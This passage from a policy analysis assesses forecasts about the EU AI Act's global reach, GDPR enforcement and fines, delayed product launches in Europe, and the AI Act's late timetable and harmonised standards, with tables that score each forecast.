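where all the amounts concern business outside the EU. R is the revenue from each version and C is the compliance cost that rises with sales. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with a separate version, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions. The cost of designing the EU version does not appear, because the company has already paid it.

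Suppose the company behind the hiring tool would earn €10 million abroad from its EU version and spend €0.4 million on the extra checks, leaving €9.6 million. A version without the checks would earn €10.1 million but cost €0.6 million to maintain separately, leaving €9.5 million, so the company would sell the EU version everywhere. If it could instead remove the checks with a simple setting that cost €0.1 million to maintain, the version without them would leave €10 million, and the company would sell that version to Americans.

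### Two forecasts from 2022

The two most careful forecasts for the AI Act came out in 2022, just after the period covered here, but they are worth including because they contain separate predictions for different parts of the law.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies would probably apply parts of the EU's AI rules worldwide, especially large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They were most confident about products already subject to safety rules, such as medical devices. They thought worldwide compliance was plausible for hiring and worker-management software, and less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets are more regional. They expected some worldwide compliance for general-purpose models, depending on whether lawmakers added duties for them and whether compliance required changes early in training.

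Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published that June by Alex Engler, was more sceptical. It also expected a clear effect on regulated products, because a factory saves money by running one production line. But foreign companies would help write the standards, so the EU would not set the rules alone. For services such as hiring, Engler distinguished connected platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network and are hard to separate by country. A developer that builds CV-ranking models for particular jobs and languages can follow the Act for its European models and skip the expensive parts elsewhere. It might keep the automatic logs everywhere, since they cost little once built.

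Engler's third prediction was that most websites worldwide would tell visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, because adding a sentence of disclosure is easier than running two chatbots. Apps might be an exception, since companies often already make separate versions for different countries.

The two forecasts disagree less than their headlines suggest. They differ most on software like the hiring tool. Siegmann and Anderljung thought buyers outside Europe might see EU compliance as a sign of quality, while Engler saw little reason for a developer to follow EU rules outside Europe.

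### What websites did after the GDPR

The GDPR provides the best evidence on how companies behave, because researchers have had years to compare what Europeans and Americans get from the same website. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services rewrote their policies when the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority adopted policies that met its requirements for users worldwide. Most services that updated their policies to comply took steps to limit at least some of the new protections to Europeans. In a summary for ProMarket, Frankenreiter called Google's and Facebook's worldwide changes "outliers, not the norm".

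Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024), in *Filling the Void*, seem to contradict this. They coded companies' policies by hand and found that 75% of companies used the same policy for their American and European websites. They concluded that EU rules spread because of the cost of following different standards within one company, whereas Frankenreiter found little sign of that mechanism. The two results are easier to reconcile than the two explanations, because a single policy can include a section that gives rights only to Europeans.

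Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* describes a study in which researchers visited 525 globally popular websites from locations in ten countries. Browsers in Germany contacted an average of 4.2 trackers per site, compared with 11.7 in California. About 28% of the sites showed cookie banners in every country, and a similar share showed them in none. The rest showed them in some countries, usually only Germany and Spain, the two EU countries in the study. The researchers called this a "Brussels shield" because the law protects Europeans without doing much for anyone else. Cookie banners also depend on an older EU privacy directive, so the GDPR is not solely responsible for them.

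There is some evidence of effects outside Europe. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), by Peukert and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites and found that even those not subject to the GDPR reduced their contacts with outside technology vendors. But the data end six months after the law took effect, and Johnson and colleagues found that vendor use on popular sites had mostly recovered by the end of 2018. A study that Siegmann and Anderljung cite found that 58% of popular websites let Americans both delete their data and take it elsewhere.

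The profit comparison helps explain why companies applied some EU rules worldwide but not others. A company that has built a "download my data" button loses little by offering it to everyone. Turning off advertising trackers, however, costs the company money for each additional visitor, so it has a reason to do that only where the law requires it. This supports Engler's more limited forecast, although the legal requirements for the hiring tool are very different from those for a website.

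### Companies that mention the AI Act

In July 2026, news reports presented a study of company disclosures as evidence that the AI Act was already spreading beyond the EU. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported that 47% of the companies citing the Act were headquartered outside the EU. The data come from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 mostly large companies. A language model extracted only explicit statements from the companies' public reports and websites. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

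Only 13% of the companies said they followed a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, about 205 companies, named the AI Act. (One page of the report gives 28.7% instead of 13%, apparently by mistake, since it also puts companies without a framework at nearly nine in ten.) About 96 of the 205 were outside the EU. The sample contains at least 2,296 non-EU companies, so only about 4% of them named the Act, compared with at least 16% of EU companies.

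A foreign headquarters does not exempt the non-EU companies from the Act, although Hajdari also writes that they have no legal obligation to follow it. An American software company that cites the Act may simply be telling its European customers that it obeys the law.

Even a sincere statement does not show that a company applies the rules outside Europe. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, used the same data to argue that the Act might become a global default, but conceded that mentions in company policies were not the real test. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems start, a better test would be to buy the same hiring tool in Lyon and Chicago and compare its instructions, logs and controls for human oversight.

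### Who signed the code of practice

General-purpose models provide earlier evidence because their developers' duties already apply. The voluntary code of practice for these developers covers transparency, copyright and safety. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains that developers that refuse to sign the code must show in another way that they obey the Act.

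Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected little worldwide compliance from Chinese companies because most of them operated mainly at home. That reason no longer holds, because Chinese open models have since found users in many countries. Even so, no large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

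A signature is a commitment about a law that already applies in Europe, so it is not in itself a Brussels Effect. But the safety chapter can still affect people elsewhere. If a developer tests one model for dangerous abilities and sells it everywhere, Americans benefit from the tests too. Repeating the tests for a separate American model would cost more, as Bradford's theory predicts.

However, the leading developers were already doing much of this. Anthropic published a safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before work on the code began. California also requires safety plans from the largest developers. To credit the EU, a researcher would need to find a test or safeguard that a company added because of the code and then used outside Europe. Similarities between the code and a company's policy could just as well mean that the code's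 drafters learned from the company.

The public summary of training data is a clearer example, because the companies' safety policies did not generally include one. By August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39 summaries and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). American novelists can also read these summaries, so the EU law benefits people outside Europe. But companies publish them because they sell in the EU, and California now requires a similar disclosure.

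Engler's forecast about chatbots is hard to score for the same reason. The law firm Stephenson Harwood noted that the Act's transparency duties took effect in August 2026, less than two weeks after the Commission published material on them. Several American states also require some chatbots to identify themselves, so a notice on an American website would not show whether EU or state rules led to it.

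### Products that arrived late or not at all

Companies have also delayed products in Europe or withheld them altogether. Siegmann and Anderljung had mentioned that firms might take longer to place products on the EU market. The best-known cases involve several laws, including the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for the largest platforms.

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Reason given |
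|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | The Irish data protection authority wanted more information |
| Meta's social network Threads | July 2023 | December 2023 | Uncertainty about coming EU laws, chiefly the DMA |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023 | March 2025, with fewer features | The Irish authority's concerns about training on Europeans' posts |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | September 2024 | Licence excluded EU developers, as did that of Llama 4 in April 2025 | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
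| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | DMA rules on opening Apple's systems to competitors |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Compliance in general, with no particular law named |

Most of these products arrived within six months, but Meta AI took a year and a half. The clearest case of withholding is Meta's Llama licence, although it let Europeans use services that companies elsewhere had built on the models. Llama also fits the point about market size, because Meta gave the models away and so lost few direct sales by excluding European developers.

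None of the companies blamed the AI Act's high-risk duties, which had not yet taken effect. When Meta announced in July 2024 that it would hold back its image models, Axios reported that the company was concerned about how the GDPR affected training data, not about the AI Act. The GDPR's wording doesn't fully explain the delays either. Bard was available in Britain from the first day, although the GDPR's rules also applied there, so Google's dealings with the Irish regulator probably mattered more than the wording of the law. Sora was also late in Britain, where neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies.

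The Riyadh-based FII Institute's *Politics is local but AI is everywhere* blames regulation more broadly. It cites a survey of over 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply. These figures suggest the famous cases are not isolated. But they combine the EU with Britain, which does not have the AI Act, and developers everywhere miss launch dates. The share of developers who blamed a particular EU law would be more informative.

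Delays also do harm that a table of release dates does not show. A European start-up that gets a model five months after its American competitors may lose customers it cannot win back. But the Irish authority's questions about Bard led Google to give users more information and control over their data, so some of the waiting led to the protection the law was meant to provide.

### Threats to leave

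The most famous warning came from Facebook. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, and the Irish authority then issued a preliminary order for Facebook to stop its transfers. In a filing to Ireland's High Court that September, Facebook's Irish subsidiary argued that if it had to stop the transfers completely, it was "not clear" how it could continue to provide Facebook and Instagram in the EU.

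Newspapers reported this as a threat to leave Europe, but Facebook denied making one. The company repeated the warning in its February 2022 annual report, writing that it would "likely" be unable to offer the services in Europe without a new way to transfer data. In May 2023, the Irish authority ordered the company to suspend the transfers and imposed a record fine, but gave it several months to comply. The EU and the United States completed a new data transfer arrangement that July, before the deadline, so Facebook never had to choose between leaving and storing Europeans' data separately.

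In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar remark about the AI Act, saying that OpenAI would try to comply and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. The remark falls outside the period, but it was the best-known threat directed at the Act itself. Two days later Altman said that the company had no plans to leave, and it went on to sign the code.

Large companies have good reasons to stay in Europe. Facebook earned nearly a quarter of its revenue there in 2020, and few compliance costs could match that. But more than a thousand American news websites were still blocking European visitors in the summer of 2018, because a local American newspaper earns almost nothing from European readers. Both reactions fit Bradford's condition about market size. The condition is better at predicting which companies leave than what the companies that stay will do elsewhere.

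Companies can also try to change the rules. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties after pushback from large technology companies. It also notes that American officials linked tariff relief to changes in EU digital rules. The timing alone doesn't show how much this pressure mattered compared with the EU's stated reasons. But a company that expects to win a delay has little reason to apply the rules worldwide or leave Europe.

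### The verdicts

Bradford's 2020 book, which falls within the period, argued that companies extended EU privacy standards worldwide because of the cost of treating users differently. The largest companies fit that account, but most of the websites that researchers studied did not. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) may therefore overstate the effect's earlier reach by treating earlier digital services as the clear success.

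| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global companies extend EU privacy rules worldwide because separate versions cost more | Bradford, 2020 | Argument from market size | Google and Facebook did, but most American services in one study gave Europeans more protection | Right in direction only |
| Large US firms will probably apply the rules for high-risk systems worldwide | Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022 | Argument from market size | The duties start in December 2027 | Not yet due |
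| Some general-purpose models will follow EU rules worldwide | Siegmann and Anderljung, August 2022 | Assumption about the technology | Signatories sell the same models in many countries, but their safety policies came before the code | Right in direction only |
| AI in regulated products will show a clear Brussels Effect | Engler, June 2022 | Argument from market size | The duties start in August 2028 | Not yet due |
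| Developers of local hiring software will probably follow the Act only in the EU | Engler, June 2022 | Assumption about the technology | The duties start in December 2027 | Not yet due |
| The Act will lead most websites and apps worldwide to disclose chatbots | Engler, June 2022 | Assumption about the technology | American states have similar rules, so the notices would not reveal their cause | Cannot be scored |
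| If data transfers stop, Facebook may be unable to serve the EU | Facebook, September 2020 | Reading of the legal text | A new arrangement came before the suspension took effect | Condition not met |
| OpenAI will leave Europe if it cannot comply with the AI Act | Altman, May 2023 | Reading of the legal text | OpenAI stayed and signed the code | Condition not met |

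## Was the GDPR enforced as forecast?

A company's threat to leave Europe makes sense only if it expects regulators to enforce the rules. When the GDPR started to apply in 2018, many consultants expected regulators to soon fine large companies up to 4% of turnover. Within two years, campaigners were warning that a few small authorities would never finish the largest cases, which the one-stop-shop had sent to them.

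### The forecast of enormous fines

Two estimates from 2017 predate the period covered here but are the clearest examples of this reasoning. Oliver Wyman's *FTSE 100 Companies Could Face Up to £5 Billion a Year* took the large British companies with a known data breach in the previous five years and assumed each would be fined 4% of its turnover. That came to £25 billion, or £5 billion a year. According to Finextra, the consultancy Consult Hyperion expected 384 breaches at European financial institutions in the GDPR's first three years, applied the lower cap of 2%, and arrived at €4.7 billion, which it called conservative.

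Both forecasts were far off. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts total fines in the United Kingdom since 2018 at about €90 million. An earlier edition put total fines across Europe, on organisations of every kind, at about €272 million by January 2021.

The consultants had assumed that a breach would bring the maximum fine. Article 83 requires authorities to keep fines proportionate and to consider how serious the infringement was, whether it was deliberate and how far the company cooperated. Even the largest GDPR fine so far, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in May 2023, was about 1% of Meta's turnover.

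Regulators made more modest forecasts, mostly about timing. In October 2018 Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, expected the first fines by the end of the year, according to The Hill's *EU data regulator says GDPR fines coming*. A German authority fined a chat website €20,000 that November.

Helen Dixon's forecasts were less accurate. In May 2019 she told a Dublin conference that she would send draft decisions to her EU colleagues that summer, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *GDPR one year on*. BloombergQuint's *Facebook's Irish Privacy Probe Nears Conclusion This Summer* reports that she also told the US Senate her office would "conclude decisions in some of them" over the summer. She probably meant drafts there too, since she did not expect final decisions before 2020. Her first draft decision on a Big Tech company, Twitter, went out in May 2020. The WhatsApp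 draft, which Meyer (2019) had reported was due in December 2019, went out a year late.

At the same Dublin conference, Ken Macdonald of the British regulator said a large UK fine was a few weeks away. In July 2019 his office announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million, but the final fine, in October 2020, was £20 million.

### The forecast of no enforcement

In February 2012, when the GDPR was still a proposal, an Irish Times columnist pointed out that Ireland had courted multinational internet companies, so its data protection authority would end up regulating them for all of Europe and would need the resources to do it (recalled in The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*).

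Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, asked every EU data protection authority how many technical specialists worked on investigations, and published the results in *Europe's governments are failing the GDPR* (April 2020). The authorities had 305 specialists in total, almost a third of them in Germany. Ireland had 21 and led more cross-border cases than any other country. Half of the national authorities had annual budgets of €5 million or less. Brave argued that authorities hesitated to act against large technology companies because they could not afford to defend their decisions in court, and warned that the GDPR was "at risk of failing".

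A month later, the digital rights group Access Now reached a similar conclusion in its two-year review. It counted only 231 fines and sanctions between May 2018 and March 2020, according to The Irish Times' *GDPR is two years old but still lacking resources*.

The European Commission was more hopeful. Its *Data protection as a pillar of citizens' empowerment* (2020) called it premature to draw definite conclusions and expected more experience to help with most of the problems. It reported that authorities' combined staff had grown by 42% and their budgets by 49% between 2016 and 2019, but conceded that resources were still uneven and "not yet satisfactory overall". By the end of 2019, authorities had submitted 141 draft decisions through the one-stop-shop, and 79 had become final. The important cases against large technology companies were still pending.

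The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Europe's enforcement paralysis* (September 2021) reported that Ireland was leading 164 significant cross-border cases but had sent only four draft decisions to its European colleagues in three years. Critics most often quoted the resulting figure, that 98% of the cases were unresolved.

These warnings came from fewer independent sources than they seem to, because Johnny Ryan and Alan Toner wrote both the Brave report and the ICCL report. ICCL also calculated the backlog by subtracting draft decisions from cases, so a complaint that Ireland had settled without a draft decision could still count as unresolved.

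The ICCL report also weakens Brave's explanation. Spain's authority had a smaller budget than Ireland's, €15.8 million against €19.1 million, yet it produced 41 draft decisions. Many of the Spanish cases must have been simpler than an investigation of WhatsApp, but money alone can't explain a tenfold difference.

### How a cross-border case moves, and where it stalls

1. **Complaint.** People usually complain to their own country's authority, which passes the case to the lead authority. Countries have different rules on which complaints they accept and how long they may take. Many cases end here, because Ireland settled 83% of its cross-border complaints amicably, according to a later ICCL report covered in The Independent's *75% of Irish data watchdog’s GDPR decisions since 2018 overruled*.
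2. **Investigation.** The lead authority gathers evidence and hears the company's side, often several times. The GDPR sets no deadline for this, and it is where most of the years go.
3. **Draft decision.** The lead authority sends a draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. A dispute over a small company might concern two or three countries, but one over Facebook concerns them all. Dixon therefore predicted a large number of objections, according to MLex's *Ireland's Big Tech GDPR probes likely to get flak*.
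4. **Binding decision.** If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board votes on it, normally within two months. The lead authority must then adopt a final decision that follows the vote.
5. **Courts.** The company can appeal in the lead authority's country, and often tries to challenge the Board's decision in the EU's own courts as well. There is no deadline here either.

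The case over Google's tracking of users' locations shows how long enforcement can take. Consumer groups complained in November 2018, and two years later their complaints were still unresolved, according to *GDPR enforcement must level up to catch big tech, report warns* (2020). Ireland had opened its investigation earlier in 2020. In September 2026, it announced a fine of €403 million after finding that Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly through three of its features (The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026)). The fine came almost eight years after the complaints and was about 0.1% of the turnover of Google's parent company. A court must confirm the fine before Google owes anything, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

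The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a set of complaints that noyb filed in May 2018, in the GDPR's first days, against Google in France and against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in other countries. The French authority decided that the one-stop-shop did not apply because Google's Irish office did not yet control the relevant processing, and it fined Google €50 million eight months after the complaint. The other three complaints went to Ireland, which took more than four and a half years to decide them but imposed much larger fines on Facebook and Instagram, totalling €390 million.

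The fines were larger mainly because other countries insisted. Ireland had proposed a fine of at most €36 million for Facebook. It had proposed €30 million to €50 million for WhatsApp's privacy notices, which the Board's intervention raised to €225 million. It had proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but Meta was fined a record €1.2 billion. By early 2023 the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU-wide cases, according to ICCL's count.

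ICCL wrote in 2021 that no other authority could intervene once Ireland asserted its lead role. This was true of the investigation stage, which is why the delays were so long. But after Ireland produced a draft decision, the other authorities could and did outvote it.

### What the fines add up to

The table combines DLA Piper's annual totals for the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom with the Irish authority's list of fines. DLA Piper's years begin in late January, so the shares are approximate.

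| Year | All fines | Irish fines | Irish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to January 2020 | €114m | None | 0% |
| 2020 | €159m | €0.8m | Under 1% |
| 2021 | €1.1bn | €225m | 20% |
| 2022 | €1.64bn | €1.08bn | 66% |
| 2023 | €1.78bn | €1.55bn | 87% |
| 2024 | €1.2bn | €652m | 54% |
| 2025 | €1.2bn | €531m | 44% |

GDPR fines across all countries totalled €7.1 billion by January 2026, and Ireland had imposed €4.04 billion of that, or 57%. Fines fell in 2024 almost entirely because there was no other fine as large as Meta's, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *DPC again leads the way in GDPR fines* (2025). Ireland's largest fine in 2025 was €530 million against TikTok, for letting staff in China access Europeans' data without adequate protection. Its fines in 2026 include €403 million against Google and €11 million against the company behind Tinder.

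The ten largest fines make up nearly two-thirds of the money, and nine of them were against large technology companies. Most fines are small. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) lists 2,685 fines with complete details. Spain has published the most of any country for seven years running, many of them for unlawful security cameras, which does not fit the claim that nobody enforced the GDPR.

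Courts have also removed one of the largest fines. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court there upheld the decision in March 2025. A year later, on further appeal, the fine was set aside and the case sent back to the regulator. Without that fine, the €7.1 billion total falls to about €6.4 billion and Ireland's share rises to 64%.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page also allows a rough estimate of how long cases take, because its inquiry numbers seem to include the year and month each inquiry began. If they do, ten decisions against large technology companies took between 19 months and just over six years, with a median of about three years. These figures exclude any time between the complaint and the start of the inquiry.

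### Almost none of the money has arrived

By April 2026 Ireland had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines, or 0.5%. One €17 million fine on Meta, for poor records of its security measures, accounts for 85% of that €20 million. The only other Big Tech fine listed as collected is Twitter's €450,000. The rest came mostly from Irish public bodies, banks and health organisations, which had less reason to spend years in court.

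The companies can lawfully hold on to the money because, under Irish law, a fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, and the authority can't collect while an appeal is pending. Some of those appeals depend on other cases. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's binding decision directly, which sent a dispute over a 2021 fine back to a lower EU court.

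Press reports made collection look even worse than it was. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reported that less than 10% of the fines from 2020 had been paid, but the authority's list marks all six as collected. The newspaper's yearly figures seem to count the money received each year, regardless of when the authority imposed the fines.

The decisions on Facebook and Instagram changed what Meta did, even though the €390 million in fines had not been paid. Meta stopped claiming that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised advertising, and in November 2023 it began asking Europeans to consent or pay for a version without adverts. These changes affected users far more than paying the fines to the Irish treasury would have, though regulators and courts are still arguing about whether consent on those terms is freely given.

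### Cases against AI companies

The one-stop-shop does not protect a company with no EU base, so any national authority can act against it. In May 2021, campaigners complained about Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition based on billions of photographs copied from the internet. By the end of 2022, Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million, and in 2024 the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million.

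These decisions came much faster than Ireland's, but the fines were no easier to collect. DLA Piper says penalties remain hard to enforce because Clearview has no presence in the EU. The Dutch authority said it would investigate whether the company's directors could be personally liable, and in October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview's managers. Letting each national authority handle its own cases would therefore have solved only part of the problem critics saw in Ireland.

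Italy also acted first on ChatGPT. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew the chatbot from the country for about four weeks while it added an age check, more information for users and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but a court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. The emergency order has so far had more effect than the fine. OpenAI opened an Irish base in early 2024, and new cross-border complaints about the company now go to Ireland's authority.

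In 2025, Italy imposed a smaller fine of €5 million on the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. The authority found that the company had not identified a legal ground for using people's data and had no age checks, although the company said it excluded minors.

The largest disputes about AI training have so far led to negotiated changes rather than large fines. Meta paused its plan to train on Europeans' public posts in June 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The authority consulted the other regulators and made recommendations, which it says led to significant improvements. Meta began training in May 2025, after a German court refused a consumer group's request to stop it. In August 2024, Elon Musk's X agreed to suspend its use of some European posts to train the Grok chatbot within days of the Irish authority taking it to court, a case that critics of Ireland's slowness rarely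 mention.

The underlying question is whether developers can rely on a "legitimate interest" to train on personal data without consent. The Commission's separate proposal to amend the GDPR would confirm that developers can, subject to safeguards such as a right to object.

### Deadlines from April 2027

The EU has now accepted that experience alone would not fix the one-stop-shop. Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, a new law on GDPR procedure, applies from 2 April 2027. It sets common rules on which complaints authorities must accept and when companies and complainants can give their views. The lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more in complex cases. Ireland opened its inquiry into Google's location tracking in February 2020, so under those limits it would have needed a draft decision by May 2022 at the latest.

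The regulation sets no deadline for the courts. Google might have received its fine about four years earlier and still not have paid it.

### The verdicts

Describing the decisions as slow and then large is more accurate than either forecast. Ireland imposed no GDPR fines before 2020. Its fines then rose from €785,000 in 2020 to €225 million in 2021, and to more than €1 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong. Few people predicted this increase. Dixon came closest in February 2021, when she said that "the momentum is building" and expected about half a dozen draft decisions on large technology companies that year, according to Competition Policy International (2021).

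The critics can fairly reply that a fine shouldn't count as large until it is paid. They were right about the delay and about appeals being a serious obstacle. But Brave thought the cost of appeals would keep authorities from deciding against Big Tech. Ireland did decide against Big Tech, and its decisions were then held up in court. The table treats the reports by Access Now and ICCL as forecasts that the paralysis would continue, although they mostly described the present. It also includes ICCL's separate warning about Ireland's future as a technology hub.

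| Claim | Who and when | Type of reasoning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland's authority will regulate the multinationals for all of Europe and need more resources | Irish Times columnist, February 2012 (early, but the first clear warning) | Reading of the legal text | It led most of the largest cases, and its budget grew severalfold | Right |
| Large British companies could face up to £5 billion a year in fines | Oliver Wyman, May 2017 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | UK fines total about €90 million since 2018, but the figure was only an upper limit | Cannot be scored |
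| Financial institutions face €4.7 billion in fines within three years, on a conservative estimate | Consult Hyperion, 2017 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Fines on all organisations came to about €272 million by January 2021 | Wrong |
| The first GDPR fines will come by the end of 2018 | Buttarelli, October 2018 | Argument from enforcement capacity | A German authority fined a chat website that November | Right |
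| Ireland will send out Big Tech draft decisions in summer 2019 | Dixon, May 2019 | Official target stated as a forecast | The first went out in May 2020 | Wrong |
| A large British fine is a few weeks away | Macdonald, May 2019 | Official target stated as a forecast | The regulator proposed £183 million in July 2019 and imposed £20 million in October 2020 | Right in direction only |
| Other authorities will raise many objections to Irish drafts | Dixon, before the first drafts | Reading of the legal text | They did, and the Board overruled Ireland in most of its EU-wide decisions | Right |
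| The GDPR is at risk of failing because governments underfund authorities | Brave, April 2020 | Argument from enforcement capacity | "At risk" fits any outcome | Cannot be scored |
| Most problems will ease with experience | European Commission, June 2020 | Extrapolation of costs or trends | Decisions increased, but the EU needed a new law on procedure | Right in direction only |
| Enforcement against Big Tech will stay paralysed | Access Now, May 2020; ICCL, September 2021 | Argument from enforcement capacity | Cases took years, but Ireland imposed over €4 billion, nearly all of it uncollected | Right in direction only |
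| Ireland will become irrelevant as a technology hub | ICCL, 2021 | Argument from enforcement capacity | Google, Meta and TikTok still have their main EU bases there | Wrong |

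## Did the AI Act arrive on time, with working enforcement?

Unlike the GDPR, which at least started on schedule, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not started. Slow lawmaking and late preparation therefore matter as much here as timid regulators.

### The timetable of 2021

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it expected the first harmonised standards to appear in the Official Journal in 2024 or 2025, about when companies would have to start complying (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). The Commission also gave the second half of 2024 as the earliest the duties could start. A later start would not contradict that forecast, so the expectation about standards is the better one to score.

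The draft gave companies two years to prepare once the law was in force, so for the rules to apply in late 2024, lawmakers had to finish in the second half of 2022, 14 to 20 months after the proposal. They took 39 months. The Council of the EU agreed on its negotiating position only in December 2022, Parliament followed in June 2023, and the two sides reached a deal in December 2023.

Even forecasts made a few months before the Act's publication gave dates that were too early. In March 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) put publication in May and the first bans in December. The EU published the Act in July, and the bans started in February 2025. In early 2022, just after the period covered here, people concerned about long-term AI risk made a better forecast, expecting the debate to last until 2023.

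| Stage | Date expected in 2021 | Actual or current date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | Second half of 2022 | 1 August 2024 | 19–25 months |
| First harmonised standard in the Official Journal | 2024–2025 | 14 October 2026 | 9–33 months |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, as adopted in 2024 | Second half of 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 19–25 months |
| The same duties after the Digital Omnibus | Second half of 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 35–41 months |
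| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Second half of 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 43–49 months |

For hiring tools and other Annex III uses, slow negotiations cost more time than the Omnibus did, since the Omnibus added only 16 months.

Other large EU digital laws show how ambitious the original plan was. The Data Governance Act covers data sharing, and the Digital Services Act covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms.

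| Law | Proposed | Months until in force | Months until it generally applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | January 2012 | 52 | 76 |
| Data Governance Act | November 2020 | 19 | 34 |
| Digital Markets Act | December 2020 | 23 | 29 |
| Digital Services Act | December 2020 | 23 | 38 |
| AI Act | April 2021 | 39 | 79, for Annex III duties |

Only the Data Governance Act entered into force as quickly as the Commission's plan for the AI Act required. Of the other four laws, lawmakers had finished only the GDPR by April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The GDPR took 76 months from proposal to application, with 52 for lawmaking and 24 for companies to prepare. Adding 76 months to the date of the AI proposal would have given a forecast of August 2027, four months before the current date for Annex III duties. That forecast would have been close partly by luck, because the AI Act's 79 months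 are split almost evenly between lawmaking and preparation.

Several parts of the Act, including the first bans and the duties for general-purpose models, took effect on the dates in the adopted text. None of them needed harmonised standards.

### Who writes the real rules?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were the most important organisations in the draft, although it never mentioned them. They wrote that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur.

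They reasoned from the way EU product law works. Standards are voluntary in theory, but a toymaker selling trampolines follows the European standard for them because that is cheaper and safer than relying on its own reading of the law. The draft AI Act went further by requiring even companies that chose another way to comply to take the relevant standards into account when managing risks.

For a trampoline, this mostly leaves engineering questions to engineers, but for the hiring tool, someone has to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, which is a question about rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that consumer groups rarely have the money or expertise to take part in standards committees, that most of the affected communities have no experience of them, and that the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. They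 also saw a risk that judges would treat the arrangement as an unlawful transfer of public power to private bodies.

Later scholars agreed with much of this. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the Act leaves the decisions entirely to standards organisations. It also objects that a system counts as compliant once it meets a specification, even if the changes made to meet it harmed the system in other ways. For example, a developer might adjust the hiring tool until it passes a test of equal scores for men and women, and in doing so make it worse at judging older applicants. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how the EU intends to connect technical standards with fundamental rights at all, since the two come from such different fields. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints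 about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about how open and inclusive the standard-setting process was.

In a March 2024 case about toy-safety standards, the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in being able to read them. The ruling supports the scholars' view that standards bodies make rules. It does not support their stronger suggestion that the system might be unlawful, and no court has struck the system down.

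### The missing standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's text was published, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to a European Commission presentation, it then moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. Even if the standards bodies had met the new deadline, companies would have had no time to use the standards before the duties began.

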